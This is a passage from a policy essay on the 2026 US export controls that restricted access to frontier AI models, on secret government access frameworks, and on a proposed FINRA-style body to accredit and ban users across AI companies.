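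Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the facts. In its tests, much weaker models could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report that had alarmed officials. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged Fable's safeguards extremely strong before and after the repair. The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't publish, but other agencies could have reviewed it in secret. However, the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

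A government needs to be able to act within hours. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's hacking skills, waiting for a hearing would have been foolish. But that justifies only an emergency order that lasts a few days and is followed by written reasons and a review by somebody who didn't issue it.

### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included government agencies and major companies. Lutnick's letter also exempted the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it didn't mention Fable 5. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

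Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but the government continued to influence who got access. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their partner lists under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's anonymous sources disagreed.

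### Rules that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and showed it to the companies taking part, but not to the public. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that under the framework, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios couldn't establish who the trusted partners would be or whether any foreign government could qualify.

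The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes trusted partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but an organisation that wants it can't look up what to submit.

The government has a good reason to hide its test questions, since a hostile state could learn from them what American officials fear most. That reason doesn't apply to the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. Anthropic publishes the evidence it asks for at each tier, so it has been more open than the government on this point.

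The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. This is plausible, because any company considering whether to decline will remember what happened to Anthropic in June. But by October Anthropic was choosing the users for its lower tiers itself and reviewing those for the highest tier jointly with the government. The published rules don't show that officials approve every user.

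### Nationality as a criterion

A user's nationality can affect the risk of giving them access. A foreign user may be out of reach of American police, and a foreign government may be able to force its citizens to hand over what they learn. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

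The order was far broader than that fear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It applied equally to an engineer at a Canadian hospital and a Russian intelligence officer.

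The order also failed to exclude many dangerous people. An American extortionist could keep using the models, and so could an American paid by a foreign government. Under the definition, a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated, so a foreign intelligence service could qualify as American by setting up a shell company in Delaware.

Nationality isn't a good criterion even if foreign applicants are more likely to be misusers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 100,000 applicants in the earlier example are foreign, and that they include 16 of the 20 misusers. Foreign applicants are then four times as likely as domestic ones to be misusers. Refusing them all would stop those 16 but also exclude 49,984 people who meant no harm. That is about 3,100 harmless people excluded for each misuser stopped, compared with about 278 under the moderate check.

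The rule does particular damage inside companies, because AI laboratories and security firms employ many foreigners. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A French engineer in San Francisco could lose access to a model that colleagues were still using. In his second letter, Lutnick exempted foreign staff at approved institutions, effectively conceding that a person's employer was a better guide to risk than their nationality.

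*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that an allied government that can lose access overnight has a reason to build its own models or rely on open-weight ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A user who switches to a downloaded model is no longer subject to any American checks, so a broad ban can weaken the control it was meant to strengthen.

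A narrower rule would cover more of the risks that worry officials. It could be based on who owns an organisation, which government can compel it to hand over its access, and whether it works for a foreign military. Semafor reported that the US was worried about one Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, because of its links to China. The government could have addressed that concern by refusing access to that company alone.

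### What American and EU law allow

The American restrictions of 2026 rested on an executive order and on export rules written before the restricted models existed. No federal statute specifies who may use them. The legal dispute is over whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that the Commerce Department already has power over remote access. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department this power and would hardly be needed if the department already had it.

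The department's best reply is that rivals can train their own models on a restricted model's answers, so some of the technology does get out. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the same rules exclude "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considers the government's authority plausible. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government has since withdrawn the controls, so the courts may never rule on the question.

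EU law lets regulators supervise AI developers but leaves developers to choose their users. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, with help from independent experts. The Act's code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safety measure but doesn't explain how to vet them. The main difference RUSI sees between the EU and the United States is that the EU's powers are set out in a published statute, while the American threshold is classified.

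### How FINRA licenses brokers

FINRA, which would administer the proposed investor exam, is a useful model for an accrediting body, although it mainly regulates people who sell investments. It is a private non-profit supervised by the SEC, and almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must join. FINRA writes and runs the licensing exams with help from people in the industry. Brokers who change firms don't normally have to retake them.

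FINRA also shares information about brokers' past misconduct. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file a form explaining why, and other firms can read the form before hiring the broker. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history online. If FINRA bars someone, no member firm may employ them as a broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

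Sharing information about misconduct has proved much less effective than sharing a ban. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Their new employers could see the record and hired them anyway, perhaps because an adviser who brings in clients is worth the risk. An AI company would be similarly tempted to accept a large customer despite seeing a rival's warning.

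FINRA isn't fully independent, since fees from the firms it regulates pay for much of its work. But public members outnumber industry members on its board and the SEC must approve most of its rules, and these protections matter more than its private status.

### What an AI accreditor would need

Nobody appears to have published a full design for such a body. RUSI calls for shared benchmarks and processes for access across the industry but doesn't say who should run them. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for shared exclusion lists covers only biology.

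Common standards would have to come first. Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red ask for different evidence and unlock different things, so a certificate marked only "approved" would be useless. It would have to list what the accreditor checked, when, and for what kind of work. As a modest precedent for rivals agreeing on a scale, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a way to score jailbreaks by how much capability each unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Scoring people is harder because applicants can lie about their backgrounds.

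Companies would then have to recognise the certificate. Each could still ask about the applicant's current project and refuse anyone it distrusted, but it wouldn't repeat the identity and background checks. Small AI companies would gain the most, since they can't afford a large vetting team.

The strongest argument for a common body is that it could ban a misuser from every company at once. Suppose a misuser tries four AI companies in turn, and each has an 80% chance of stopping them before they do any damage. If the companies don't share their bans, the misuser has a 59% chance of doing damage through at least one company. If the first ban applies everywhere and the misuser can't return under another name, the chance is 20%.

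Shared bans also make a mistake more harmful. If each company wrongly bans 1% of its honest users a year, a tester who uses all four has about a 4% chance each year of at least one wrongful ban. After one such ban, the tester could keep working with the other three models if bans were separate, but may lose a livelihood if they are shared.

AI companies that simply circulated a blacklist would risk breaking American antitrust law. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms run by Harold Silver, and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by organising a collective refusal to deal without giving notice, reasons or a hearing. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has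 had a chance to review the decision.

One solution is to let companies suspend users but leave permanent removal to the accreditor. The company that detects the misuse would suspend the user's account at once and alert the other companies, which could suspend the user for, say, a week. The accreditor would then hear the user's side and decide whether to revoke the certificate everywhere. Government agencies could tell the accreditor that an applicant is a security risk without revealing how they know, as long as a judge or inspector with clearance could check the claim.

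Oversight would also have to cover how the accreditor is funded. If AI companies paid it for each user it approved, it would have a reason to approve too many, so a fixed levy on the companies would be safer. The accreditor should also publish the refusal figures that AI companies now keep private, and let outside researchers check a sample of its decisions.

An accreditor couldn't have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June, because the export order would have overridden its certificates just as it overrode Anthropic's decisions. Only Congress or the courts can limit that power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. To cover user access, such a statute would need to set a published standard for cutting users off, require written reasons within days, and make each order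 expire unless an independent reviewer renews it.
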